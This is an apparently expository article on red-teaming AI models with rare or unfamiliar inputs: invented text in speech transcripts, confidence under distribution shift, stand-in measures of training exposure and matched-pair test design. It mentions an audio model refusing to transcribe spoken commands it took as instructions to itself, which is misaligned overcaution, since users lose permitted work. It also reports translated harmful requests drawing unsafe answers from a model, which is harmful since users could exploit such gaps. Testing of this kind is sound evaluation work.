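# Red-teaming AI models on unfamiliar inputs: do they fail quietly, fail confidently, or flag their own errors?

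## What these tests ask, and why average scores do not answer it

Red-teaming an AI model means searching for inputs on which it fails before users come across them. Much of that work concerns harmful requests, but some concerns underrepresented inputs, which are ordinary requests of a kind that was rare or absent in the model's training data, its tests, or both. Examples include questions in a language with few speakers, about an obscure person, about last week's news, or in an odd file format. Testers want to know how often the model gets these inputs wrong and whether anything in the output would alert the user to a possible error.

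### A case from speech recognition

In the spring of 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system (*Careless Whisper*, 2024). The recordings came from an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group without it. Many of the transcripts were highly accurate, but in 187 recordings (1.4%), Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken.

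The additions were usually fluent. One speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, and the transcript went on to a mixing bowl and softened butter. On a second run of the same clip, it went on to something dipped in egg wash. The team used this variation to find additions. They ran everything twice, looked for passages that changed between runs and went beyond what the person had said, and checked the candidates by hand. This method would miss an addition that came out identically both times, so 1.4% is probably an undercount. About 38% of the affected transcripts contained material the team classed as harmful, such as violence, made-up names and illnesses, or a video host thanking viewers.

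Transcripts contained invented text for 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of the control group. The team suspected that silence contributed to the inventions. Stretches without a voice made up 41% of the aphasia recordings and 15% of the control recordings, and within each group, recordings with invented text had slightly more of these stretches.

When the team reran the 187 recordings in December 2023, after an update to Whisper, it still invented text for only 12 of them. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI invented none on the same recordings, and the team took the problem to be specific to OpenAI. That comparison was weak evidence, because the recordings had been selected for Whisper's failures on them. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a wider follow-up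 by the same team, again found invented text only in Whisper's output, but its transcripts date from October 2023.

Newer work shows that inventing text is not limited to one vendor's speech models. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators check seven models, three of them from Nvidia, on difficult clips from company earnings calls. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips. These rates don't represent normal use, because the team chose the clips on which the models disagreed most. Many of the inventions were also minor, such as a stray "okay" or "thank you".

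Whisper's tendency to produce transcripts for audio that contains no speech has also been hard to eliminate. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted the model's internal activations and cut the rate for its large-v3 version from 87% of non-speech clips to 27%. The starting rate depends heavily on the clips, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test that put it at 40%. The defect can also spread since, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out, other speech models have been trained on Whisper's transcripts.

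*Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a simple classifier can separate speech from non-speech using Whisper's internal activations, even on clips where Whisper transcribes noise as coherent words. The activations therefore contain information that could be used to flag these errors, but it doesn't appear in the transcript.

### Distribution, shift and four kinds of input

A distribution here is the mix of inputs, meaning which kinds appear and how often. The training distribution is the mix in the data the model learned from, and the test distribution is the mix in the benchmark that produced its score. Distribution shift is the difference between the mix users send and the mix in the training or test data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) names two common causes. One is sample bias, as when people collecting speech data record few speakers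 with aphasia. The other is change over time, as when a new drug comes out and doctors start dictating its name.

"Rare", "new", "hard" and "adversarial" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A red team that mixes them up will misread its results.

Rare inputs appear in the training data, but seldom. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used news stories sorted into 52 subjects, some with as few as three stories. New inputs have no counterpart in the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel created some by withholding 12 of the subjects from a classifier during training and showing it those stories afterwards. Hard inputs may be of a familiar kind, such as a badly written 4 given to a classifier trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. Adversarial inputs are built or tuned to make a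 model fail, and they need not look unusual. *Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence* (Qadeer, Chau and colleagues, 2021) notes that they also exist within the domain a model has trained on.

Real inputs can belong to several of these kinds at once, so causes are difficult to pin down. Whisper may struggle with aphasic speech because it was trained on little of it, or because long pauses and broken-off words are difficult for any transcriber. Neither study measured how much aphasic speech was in Whisper's training data. In the 2024 analysis, pauses and the number of words clearly predicted invented text, while aphasia itself was only a weak additional predictor. In the follow-up, aphasia remained a strong predictor after the team accounted for pauses, background noise and length. Unfamiliarity plausibly explains part of the problem, but nobody has isolated its effect.

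### What an average leaves out

Suppose that 98% of the requests a model receives are familiar, and that it answers 95% of those correctly. On the other 2% it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.941,

or 94.1%, less than a point below its score on familiar requests alone. Out of a million requests, the 20,000 unfamiliar ones produce 10,000 errors and the 980,000 familiar ones produce 49,000, so 2% of the traffic accounts for about 17% of the mistakes.

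Overall accuracy barely depends on the small group of unfamiliar requests. If the model got every one of them wrong, overall accuracy would still be 93.1%. An update could even raise familiar accuracy from 95% to 96% and lower unfamiliar accuracy from 50% to 1%, and a developer watching only the total would still see exactly 94.1%.

A random test sample doesn't help much either. Five hundred requests drawn from this traffic would include about ten unfamiliar ones, and a model with a true accuracy of 50% on such requests could easily get three or seven of the ten right. A benchmark built only from familiar material would include none. The failures also don't spread evenly over users. Someone who always writes in a poorly covered language would get a wrong answer about half the time.

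The speech studies contain real examples of this. Mei and colleagues scored six commercial services by word error rate, the number of wrong, added and missing words divided by the number of words spoken. The average was 0.07 for control speakers, 0.13 for people with fluent aphasia and 0.21 for people with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words. A single average for aphasia would have hidden the difference between the last two groups. The services' rankings also varied by type of aphasia. Whisper came third of six on a mild form and last on the most severe, although only 12 speakers had the severe form.

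Inventions were even more concentrated among speakers with aphasia, who accounted for 53 of the 56 that the team confirmed. That is roughly 1.2% of their recordings, compared with 0.2% of the control group's and an unremarkable 0.9% overall. All three rates are lower bounds because people checked only the most suspicious transcripts. The same pattern appears in dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), GPT-4o had a word error rate of 0.87% for mildly affected speakers and about 60% for a more severely affected group.

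Splitting the average by group is necessary, but word error rate itself still averages over words, giving each the same weight. In an example from Mei and colleagues, the transcripts "metrics" and "the mets" both score 0.5 for the phrase "the metrics", though only the first keeps the meaning. Barański and colleagues found invented text in transcripts with error rates as low as 6.25%, which most people would consider good.

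### What a wrong answer looks like to the user

Accuracy sorts outputs into right and wrong, but wrong outputs differ a great deal for someone who has to act on them. In an invented example, a model is asked when a small-town library opened, and the correct answer is 1931.

| Outcome | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Right | 1931. |
| Quiet failure | 1913. |
| Confident failure | It was definitely 1913. |
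| Flagged failure | Possibly 1913, but I have little on this library, so check with the town. |
| Recovery | 1913. No, that was the town hall; the library opened in 1931. |
| False alarm | I can't answer that. (Asked again, the model gives 1931.) |

In a quiet failure, the model gives no warning and doesn't claim to be certain. In a confident failure, it gives no warning and claims to be certain, either in words or by stating a high probability. Declining to answer also counts as a flag. A model recovers if it notices its own error and reaches the right result in the same run, without help. The table includes false alarms because a model could otherwise get a perfect score on flagging by attaching a warning to everything.

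Whisper's inventions are mostly quiet failures because they look like the rest of the transcript. Missing text can be just as quiet. *WhisperD* (2025), a study of speech by people with dementia, found that Whisper returned nothing when a speaker's voice was low. Speech models also raise false alarms. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), the refusal rate of one model, Gemma-4-12B, rose from 2.4% to about 24% when researchers added clinical information about the speaker to the prompt. The model treated recorded commands as instructions to itself and refused to carry them out, when its task was only to transcribe them.

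How a model fails is mostly a matter of convenience for a user who can check the answer. A reader who finds "orchestra violence" in a transcript, an example from Koenecke and colleagues, will work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins". But the same reader can't spot a sensible sentence that the model invented without going back to the recording. Mei and colleagues cite an Associated Press report that a medical transcription tool built on Whisper had processed more than 7 million doctor visits. A doctor reading one of those notes weeks later would struggle to tell which sentences the patient never said.

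Warnings can make a model's answers more useful even when its accuracy stays the same. In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 100 unfamiliar questions and get 50 right. The first never gives a warning, so a user who relies on its answers will be wrong half the time. The second attaches a warning to 40 of its 50 wrong answers and, mistakenly, to 10 of its right ones. A user who sets aside every answer with a warning keeps 50 answers, of which 40 (80%) are right. That user also discards 10 right answers, and whether this is acceptable depends on the use.

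### High confidence far from the training data

Researchers knew well before the current language models that a neural network can attach high confidence to an input unlike anything in its training. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They started from random images, kept those that a trained image classifier scored highest for some category, altered them at random and repeated the process. In fewer than 50 rounds, a digit classifier assigned 99.99% confidence to images that no person would read as digits. Pixel noise was less effective against a network trained on 1.3 million photographs, which reached 99% confidence in only 45 of 1,000 categories, but regular patterns fooled it in most of them. These were adversarial inputs found through a long search, so the results left open how networks behave on unfamiliar inputs that were not chosen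 to fool them.

Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, and its average confidence was 91%. This is partly because of the softmax, the final step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. The softmax uses an exponential, which magnifies small differences. With two categories, for example, a lead of 3 points in raw score becomes odds of about 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. The probabilities must also sum to one over the known categories, which did not include "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that classifiers often "fail silently", meaning with high confidence and no hint of trouble, so these are confident failures rather than quiet ones.

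Their paper also contains a more hopeful result. Confidence on noise was high, but it was usually even higher on real digits. When one of each was picked at random, the real digit had the higher confidence about 90% of the time. A tester could therefore use the ranking of confidence scores even where the scores themselves were misleading. The method did worse on inputs that were only slightly different from the training data. For a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text, the figure was 80% with tweets and 61% with blog posts, where 50% is chance. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with naming the field of out-of-distribution detection.

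Ovadia and colleagues followed in 2019 with what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. Citing that work, Qadeer and colleagues observe that a standard correction for overconfidence, fitted on familiar data, carries over poorly to unfamiliar data. Their own experiments suggest why. When they tested BERT, an early language model they had trained to sort newsgroup posts, on newsgroups absent from that training, its average confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.87, while its accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.07. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the design, which paired each unseen newsgroup with a familiar one and counted only the familiar one's label as correct. BERT's confidence did at least fall, whereas the confidence of one of their digit classifiers rose towards 100% as the images degraded into noise.

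## Finding inputs the model has seen little of

Qadeer and colleagues knew which newsgroups were missing from their classifier's training data because they had trained it themselves. Red teams rarely know this about a commercial language model, since most developers keep their training data secret. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. However, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five such summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rule until August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

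Even a complete summary would be of limited use to a tester. The official template covers kinds of sources, such as public datasets, web crawls and user data, so the summary won't show how often a particular village or dialect appears.

Testers therefore rely on stand-in measures. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested 32 models on little-known facts, estimated the models' exposure to each fact from a public body of text. It treats its results as associations, because the models' real training data may have differed from that text. The same caution applies to every measure below.

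### Counts in open text

The most direct stand-in for how often a model has seen a name or phrase is the number of times it occurs in a public corpus (a large collection of text). *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search index that counts a phrase's occurrences in RedPajama, a corpus of about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), in under 20 milliseconds on average.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models were more accurate on questions with more such documents. Counting the two together is useful because a question about a famous person's obscure grandmother would look familiar if only the famous person's name were counted.

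Counts can also be misleading because people and things have several names. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same factual questions using different names for the same subject. One of the models, Pythia-12B, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. In a preliminary test, it gave inconsistent results for 23.7% of such pairs. Models handled changes in spelling or punctuation better than aliases and abbreviations. Accuracy was associated with both the count for the name in the question and the total for all the subject's names, so testers should record both.

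Adding up the counts for all of a subject's names can inflate the total. "Us" is a listed alias of the United States, for example, and counting it would include every ordinary use of the word. The index also treats versions of a word with different capitalization or a leading space as different tokens, so *Counting Clues* (2025) searched for four variants of each term. Its joint counts only include terms that occur within 1,000 tokens of each other, so they miss a name at the start of a long document and a fact at the end. Duplicate documents also distort counts, since a name that occurs 500 times may come from one press release on 500 websites. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), more than half of the documents in several popular training collections have at least one duplicate.

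### A language's share of web text

The usual stand-in for how much of a language a model has seen is that language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the July 2026 crawl, English was the main language of 40.6% of pages, Turkish of 1.35%, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). The number of speakers would be a poor substitute, because *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts Arabic at 4.1% of the world's speakers, about six times its share of pages.

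A language's web share predicts performance fairly well. *M-GATE* (2026) found a correlation of 0.86 between the logarithm of that share and the quality of models' translations across 29 languages. German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. But Maltese scored about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares in the set, so a tester who chose it only for its low web share would have found a fairly capable model.

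Common Crawl's language shares depend on CLD2, a program that guesses each page's language and can recognise 160 languages. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues tested CLD2 and other detectors on web text labelled by people in *CommonLID* (2026). CLD2 scored 79.3 out of 100 on the 68 languages it covered, but 49.5 across all 109 in the test, because it got zero for those it couldn't recognise. Common Crawl's announcement of the benchmark, *CommonLID* (2026), includes a line of French accommodation ratings that a detector labelled as Maltese. Such mistakes hardly change the total for French, but they could make up a good part of the text counted as Maltese.

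Developers also select which web text to train on. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) points out that about 90% of Llama 2's training documents were in English, compared with about 40% of Common Crawl. The developers of the open multilingual model *Apertus* (2025) kept only 10% or 33% of the documents in 20 large languages.

Takase and Honda tried to recover the hidden mix of languages by having each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and identifying the language of each. For two sizes of Llama 2, the resulting ranking of languages agreed well with the published one (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation fell to about 0.6 for versions with further training, so the method works best when the developer has released the original model from before that training.

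### Popularity and dates

Wikipedia page views are a common measure of how well known a person, place or product is. They are free and need no corpus. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, could compare page views with actual pretraining exposure because the OLMo models have a fully public training corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens. They took the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities from each of five types, such as people and locations.

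Across all 2,000 entities, the rank correlation between page views and mentions averaged 0.76. Among the least-mentioned entities it was only 0.10, and for people and locations it was about zero. The overall correlation is probably high largely because the study compared two extremes and left out the entities in between. Page views can separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they're nearly useless for ranking the obscure ones, which a red team most needs to rank.

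Asking the larger OLMo model which of two entities was more popular worked a little better. Among the least-mentioned entities, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.31 with the number of mentions. That is still weak, and nobody can check whether it holds for models with secret training data.

Mozafari and colleagues counted page views only up to the end of 2024, when the training corpus ended. They gave Greenland as an example of a subject that can become much more popular afterwards. A tester who used this month's page views would classify such a subject as familiar even if the model had seen little about it.

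The date of an event is the cleanest stand-in for how much a model has seen about it. If a developer gives a training cutoff of March, an election result from June should be new to the model. But the cutoff is not sharp. People go on writing about an event for years, so a model may have seen much less about the month before its cutoff than about the same month two years earlier. Later rounds of training can add newer material, and a web search tool makes the cutoff irrelevant for anything it finds. Some new facts are also easy to guess, such as the re-election of a mayor with no opponent. Testers can ask about events from each of the 12 months on either side of the stated cutoff and see where accuracy drops.

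### The model's surprise

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/4, perplexity is 4. Higher values mean greater surprise. Unlike the other measures, this one comes from the model under test, provided that the developer makes token probabilities available. Otherwise testers have to use an open model, whose training data may be quite different.

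Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide the one token that matters. Suppose nine tokens in a ten-token sentence each have a probability of 0.5 and the tenth, a name, has a probability of 0.01. The sentence's perplexity is about 3.0. Replacing the name with one a hundred times less likely raises it only to 4.7, so it is better to score the name separately.

Perplexity also depends on things other than how unfamiliar the content is. Typing errors and random serial numbers raise it, while a bland sentence about an invented town may have low perplexity. Comparing perplexity between languages is unreliable because the same sentence can take 10 tokens in one language and 30 in another. Averaging over characters instead of tokens helps, although scripts differ in how much meaning a character carries.

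### Gaps in usage logs

A developer or company that runs a model can sort past requests by language, subject and format and look for categories with few entries. Users seldom ask about these, so complaints and informal checks are unlikely to have uncovered problems there. The gaps are a weaker guide to what the model saw little of in training. Few customers may ask about Roman history, for example, even though the training data contains a great deal about it.

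Logs also leave out people who gave up. If the model answered badly in Quechua last year, Quechua speakers may have stopped using it, and the logs would then understate demand. Small samples can also miss rare inputs. A sample of 3,000 requests with none in Quechua is compatible with a true share of 0.1%, which would be 1,000 requests a day on a service that receives a million.

### Distance from known examples

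An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Testers can use it to measure how far a new item lies from a set of reference items. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The distance of an item x is the mean of 1 minus this similarity over its k nearest reference items, r₁ to rₖ:

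d(x) = (1/k) × Σ (1 − cos(x, rᵢ)).

With k = 3 and similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the distance is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, used this formula with k = 100. They trained models to predict their own accuracy and used the exact questions from that training stage as reference items. The predictions tracked accuracy less closely as distance from those questions grew. A red team that doesn't have the training questions has to substitute benchmark questions or passages from an open corpus, and the distance then measures unfamiliarity relative to that substitute. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, used the same kind of similarity to steer an automated search towards likely errors.

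The choice of k affects which items look familiar. With k = 1, a single near-duplicate is enough to make an item look familiar. If k is 100 and the reference set has only ten questions about Malta, at least 90 of the neighbours of a new question about Malta will be about other topics, so the question may look unfamiliar despite its ten close matches.

Yax and colleagues list their reliance on a single embedding model as a limitation. This is more serious for rare languages, because embedding models are also trained on little text in them. Such a model may place a Maltese question about tax close to one about football because both are in Maltese. It may also place a Maltese translation far from its English original, so that a routine question looks unusual. The distance is therefore least reliable for some of the inputs a red team most wants to find.

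Language identification has the same weakness. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested GPT-5 on this task, it scored 91.8 out of 100 on 76 widely supported languages and 66.6 on a set of African languages.

Testers can check an embedding model before relying on it by translating, for example, 50 common English questions into the target language and counting how often the nearest English question is the original. If the original is nearest for 48 questions in French but only 15 in Maltese, they shouldn't use embedding distance for Maltese. They can instead translate each Maltese item into English to measure how unusual its subject is, and judge the rarity of the language separately.

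### The axes along which inputs can be rare

An input may be ordinary in one respect and rare in another. The examples below are invented.

| Axis | Familiar | Underrepresented | Measure to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and dialect | A question in standard German | The same question in Guarani, or in a Swiss German dialect | Share of web text; for a dialect, counts of its typical words |
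| Entity | A national capital | A village of 300 people | Corpus count over all its names |
| Date | A World Cup final from ten years ago | Last week's council election | Position relative to the training cutoff |
| Format or notation | A shopping list in plain text | The same list in the export format of an old stock-keeping program | Perplexity; gaps in usage logs |
| Profession | A teacher's lesson plan | A bell-founder's job sheet | Gaps in usage logs; embedding distance |
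| Unusual combination of familiar parts | A recipe, or a train timetable | A recipe laid out as a train timetable | Count of the parts together |

Dialects are easy to overlook because a language's total includes all of them. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) examined six widely used training corpora for a bias towards American English, which a figure for English as a whole would hide. Even people struggle to label dialects. In the web text that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues collected, 2,043 lines had exactly two competing labels, and for 1,218 of those, both labels were varieties of Arabic.

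A combination can be rare even when each part is common, so combinations need a different calculation. Suppose two topics each appear in 1% of a corpus of a billion documents. If they were unrelated, about 0.01% of documents, or 100,000, would contain both. If a search finds only 12, the combination is rare.

Each measure has its own errors, so an item is a safer choice when two measures agree that it is rare. An entity with a low count but many page views may have another name that the tester forgot to include, so an entity with a low count and few page views is a better candidate.

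### Separating rarity from difficulty

Like the aphasia recordings, questions about obscure things are often hard for other reasons too, such as needing more steps or finer detail. Testers can separate the effects of rarity and difficulty by writing both easy and hard questions about both common and obscure things, which gives four groups of questions.

| | Easy: look up one fact | Hard: find two dates and subtract |
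|---|---|---|
| Common | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | How many years after the Eiffel Tower was the Empire State Building completed? |
| Rare | In which country is this village chapel? | How many years after this chapel was the neighbouring one completed? |

Suppose a model gets 95% right on easy questions about common subjects, 70% on hard questions about common subjects, 75% on easy questions about rare subjects, and 40% on hard questions about rare subjects. Someone who compared only the first and last groups would find a gap of 55 points and might attribute all of it to rarity. Comparing all four groups shows that rarity lowers accuracy by 20 points on easy questions and 30 on hard ones, while difficulty lowers it by 25 points on common subjects and 35 on rare ones.

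A question's difficulty should be measured in a way that doesn't depend on how well known its subject is. One option is to give people a passage containing the facts, so that it doesn't matter whether they have heard of the subject, and record how often they answer correctly and how long they take.

Translating problems is another way to hold their difficulty roughly constant. Takase and Honda gave models the same school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 87.2% in English and 56.8% in Swahili, a gap that rarity could explain. But rarity can't explain why Gemma-3-27B solved 84.4% in Swahili and only 75.6% in Japanese, which has far more text on the web. The quality of the translations or the marking of answers might explain it, so testers should check both before drawing conclusions from a gap between languages.

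### A sampling plan with 400 questions

The following plan tests how accuracy changes as entities become rarer. It uses 1,000 entities of a single type, such as towns. In a mixed set, the rare entities could be mostly villages and the common ones mostly film stars, so a difference in accuracy could be due to type rather than rarity.

1. Draw the 1,000 towns from a broad list such as Wikidata, the open database linked to Wikipedia. Most towns on such a list are obscure, so include enough large ones to cover the whole range.
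2. Count each town's mentions in an open corpus under all its unambiguous names, after removing duplicate documents. Repeat the count in a second corpus and look into any town whose rank changes sharply.
3. Rank the towns by count and cut the list into ten bands of 100.
4. Pick 40 towns at random from each band and write one question about each. Use the same four types of question in every band, ten of each, for example about the country, the river, the year of foundation and the twin town.
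5. Have people who don't know the bands answer the questions from a reference text, and replace any that are unusually hard or easy.

Ties can make the third step unreliable. If 250 towns have a count of zero, their order is arbitrary, and so is the split between the lowest bands. It is better to put them in one group and divide the other 750 evenly. *LUMOS* (2026) draws its rare group from entities that occur exactly once, so each has at least one confirmed mention, whereas a count of zero may only mean that the search missed a spelling.

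Guessing can distort the fourth step. A model may infer the country from the sound of a town's name, and if most of the obscure towns are in France, "France" will often be right. Every band should therefore have a similar mix of countries.

Forty questions per band are enough to detect only large differences. If the model gets 36 right in the top band (90%) and 18 in the bottom band (45%), the gap is 45 points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±18 points, which is clear evidence of a drop. If it scores 60% and 50% in two neighbouring bands, the margin is about ±22 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Pooling the three rarest bands into one group and the three most common into another gives 120 questions per group and reduces the margin to at most about ±13 points.

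The bands contain equal numbers of towns but cover very unequal ranges of counts. One might run from 3 to 9 mentions and another from 80,000 to 4 million. A chart should plot accuracy against the logarithm of each band's median count, with any zero-count group shown separately. The average accuracy over all 400 questions is a poor guide to what users would see, because large towns make up a far larger share of their questions than of this sample.

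## Building test items with known answers

The sampling plan above compares questions about different towns, so the questions about obscure towns may be harder in a way that nobody measured. Matched pairs largely avoid this problem. A matched pair is two versions of one test item, one familiar and one unfamiliar, with the same correct answer. If the versions differ in only one respect, testers can attribute a change in accuracy, or in how often the model gives a warning, to that difference.

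### What a matched pair shows

Suppose a model answers the same 200 questions in English and in Maltese. It gets 180 right in English (90%) and 150 right in Maltese (75%).

| | Right in Maltese | Wrong in Maltese |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 145 | 35 |
| Wrong in English | 5 | 15 |

For 160 questions the result is the same in both languages, so the evidence about the effect of language comes from the other 40. If language made no difference, these would split about evenly. Instead, the model got 35 wrong only in Maltese and 5 wrong only in English. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100,000 tries (McNemar's test). The 15-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about ±6 points, a modest improvement on the roughly ±7 that two separate sets of 200 questions would give. The main benefit of using the same questions in both languages is that differences in difficulty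 between questions can't explain the gap.

Some of the 40 changes might have happened without any translation, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Testers can measure this by asking the English version twice. They can also reword each question in English, because any change of wording may alter an answer. If rewording alone changes the result on ten questions, a similar number of changes in the Maltese comparison would not be evidence of a language problem.

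Comparing warnings between languages is fairer when limited to questions the model got wrong in both. Suppose the model got 20 answers wrong in English and 50 in Maltese, and attached warnings to 10 of the wrong answers in each language. The share of errors with a warning fell from 50% to 20%, but 35 of the Maltese errors were on questions the model answered correctly in English, so the two groups contain different questions. The model got only 15 questions wrong in both languages. If it flagged eight of those in English and three in Maltese, that would suggest it flags its errors less often in Maltese, although 15 questions are too few to be sure.

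*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used matched prompts to test whether a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would comply with harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe responses to 75 requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe responses (9.3%) to the 375 translations of those requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The choice of requests can't explain this difference. Mistakes in the translation or scoring might explain part of it, because one program translated the requests and another small model judged the responses.

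### One question in five versions

In this invented example, the original question reads: "A museum in Paris opens at 9:30. A tour starts 45 minutes later and lasts 1 hour and 20 minutes. When does the tour end?"

| Version | What changes | Correct answer | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Nothing | 11:35 | The baseline |
| Language | A native speaker translates the question into Maltese, keeping Paris and the figures | 11:35 | The effect of the language |
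| Name | Żejtun, a town in Malta, replaces Paris | 11:35 | The effect of a rarer name |
| Notation | "PT45M" and "PT1H20M", a format for durations in computer files, replace the words | 11:35 | The effect of the notation |
| Unanswerable twin | The question no longer gives the length of the tour | There isn't enough information | Whether the model notices that something is missing |

The version with Żejtun tests whether an unfamiliar name disturbs the model's reasoning, not what the model knows about the town, because the question supplies every fact it needs. If a question tests knowledge, such as when the museum was founded, changing the town would change the answer. Testers can instead use another name for the same thing, as Nishida and colleagues did when they asked about David Guetta under his pseudonym Jack Back.

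It is easy to change two things at once by accident. Writing the 45 minutes as "0.75 hours" would be less familiar, but the added conversion would also make the question harder. Translation can even change the answer. If the original used the British phrase "half nine" for 9:30, a word-for-word German version would say "halb neun", which means 8:30. The tour would then end at 10:35, and a model that correctly gave that time would be marked wrong.

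Testers can combine changes once they know the effect of each. If asking in Maltese lowers accuracy by 10 points and using rare names lowers it by 5, doing both might lower it by much more than 15. One question isn't enough to measure these effects, so a real test would need a few hundred, each in all five versions.

### Changing familiar items

Testers who translate items have to decide how much the translator may adapt them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which translators had to leave names, numerals, computer code and ciphers unchanged. This rule makes translators less likely to change the correct answer by mistake. However, it also put English names in the middle of Farsi sentences, which run from right to left, and the team that checked the Farsi responses couldn't tell how much the mixture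 had affected the models.

Mixed-language prompts are worth testing because many people write that way, but they should be separate from the full translations, so that each question exists in English, in Farsi and in a mixture of the two. Dialect versions should come from people who speak the dialect, because swapping a few words in a standard text can produce something no speaker would type. A failure on such a text would be weak evidence of how the model treats real users. Formality also matters, because the Farsi prompts in the exercise were formal and people may write to a chatbot informally.

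Adapting a question's names, places and customs to the country makes it more natural, but it changes more than the language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) is a useful example because it treats literal and culturally adapted prompts as separate conditions.

Translating a multiple-choice question and its options separately can give away the answer through grammatical gender, according to *Recovered in Translation* (2026). For example, an adjective in the question might agree with only one of the options, and a model could pick that option without understanding the question.

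### Translation errors that look like model errors

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals had translated into ten languages. GPT-5 initially scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, which looked like a serious weakness in a language with plenty of training data.

More than half of this gap came from the program that extracted the final number from each response. It deleted commas, which separate thousands in English but mark decimals in French, so it would have read a price of "12,00" as 1200. A better program raised the French score to 90.0%. Correcting the questions raised it to 98.4%, three questions below the English score of 99.6%. Gemma 3 27B's Bengali score rose even more, from 45.2% to 86.4%, once the program could read Bengali digits.

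Many of the translation errors were small. In one German problem, "every second glass" had become "each additional glass", and in another, "5 less" had become "5 times less". Some errors did no harm. When "Tuesday" became "Thursday", most models still worked out what the problem meant.

These corrections may also help explain a result from Takase and Honda, who found that Gemma-3-27B did better at school mathematics in Swahili than in Japanese. In Peter and colleagues' tests, the model scored slightly higher in Swahili than in Japanese before the corrections (86.4% to 85.6%) and slightly lower afterwards (91.6% to 93.2%). Some gaps between languages remained after the corrections. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, still scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

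Machine translation introduces errors on a larger scale. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied popular benchmarks that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. In one Slovenian problem, the translation changed feet to metres, which made the calculation invalid. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on translations with at least one marked error, even after the team controlled for whether the model had solved the English original and for flaws in that original. GPT-5.2 marked errors in 63% of the translations, which implies an overall loss of about 4 points. The result is a correlation, and the ranking of the eight models hardly changed.

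A few bad items can account for most of the apparent failures. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 95% in both languages, but the translator has changed the correct answer to 8% of the questions without anyone updating the key. If the model's answers to those questions never match the key, its measured accuracy in the second language is

0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874,

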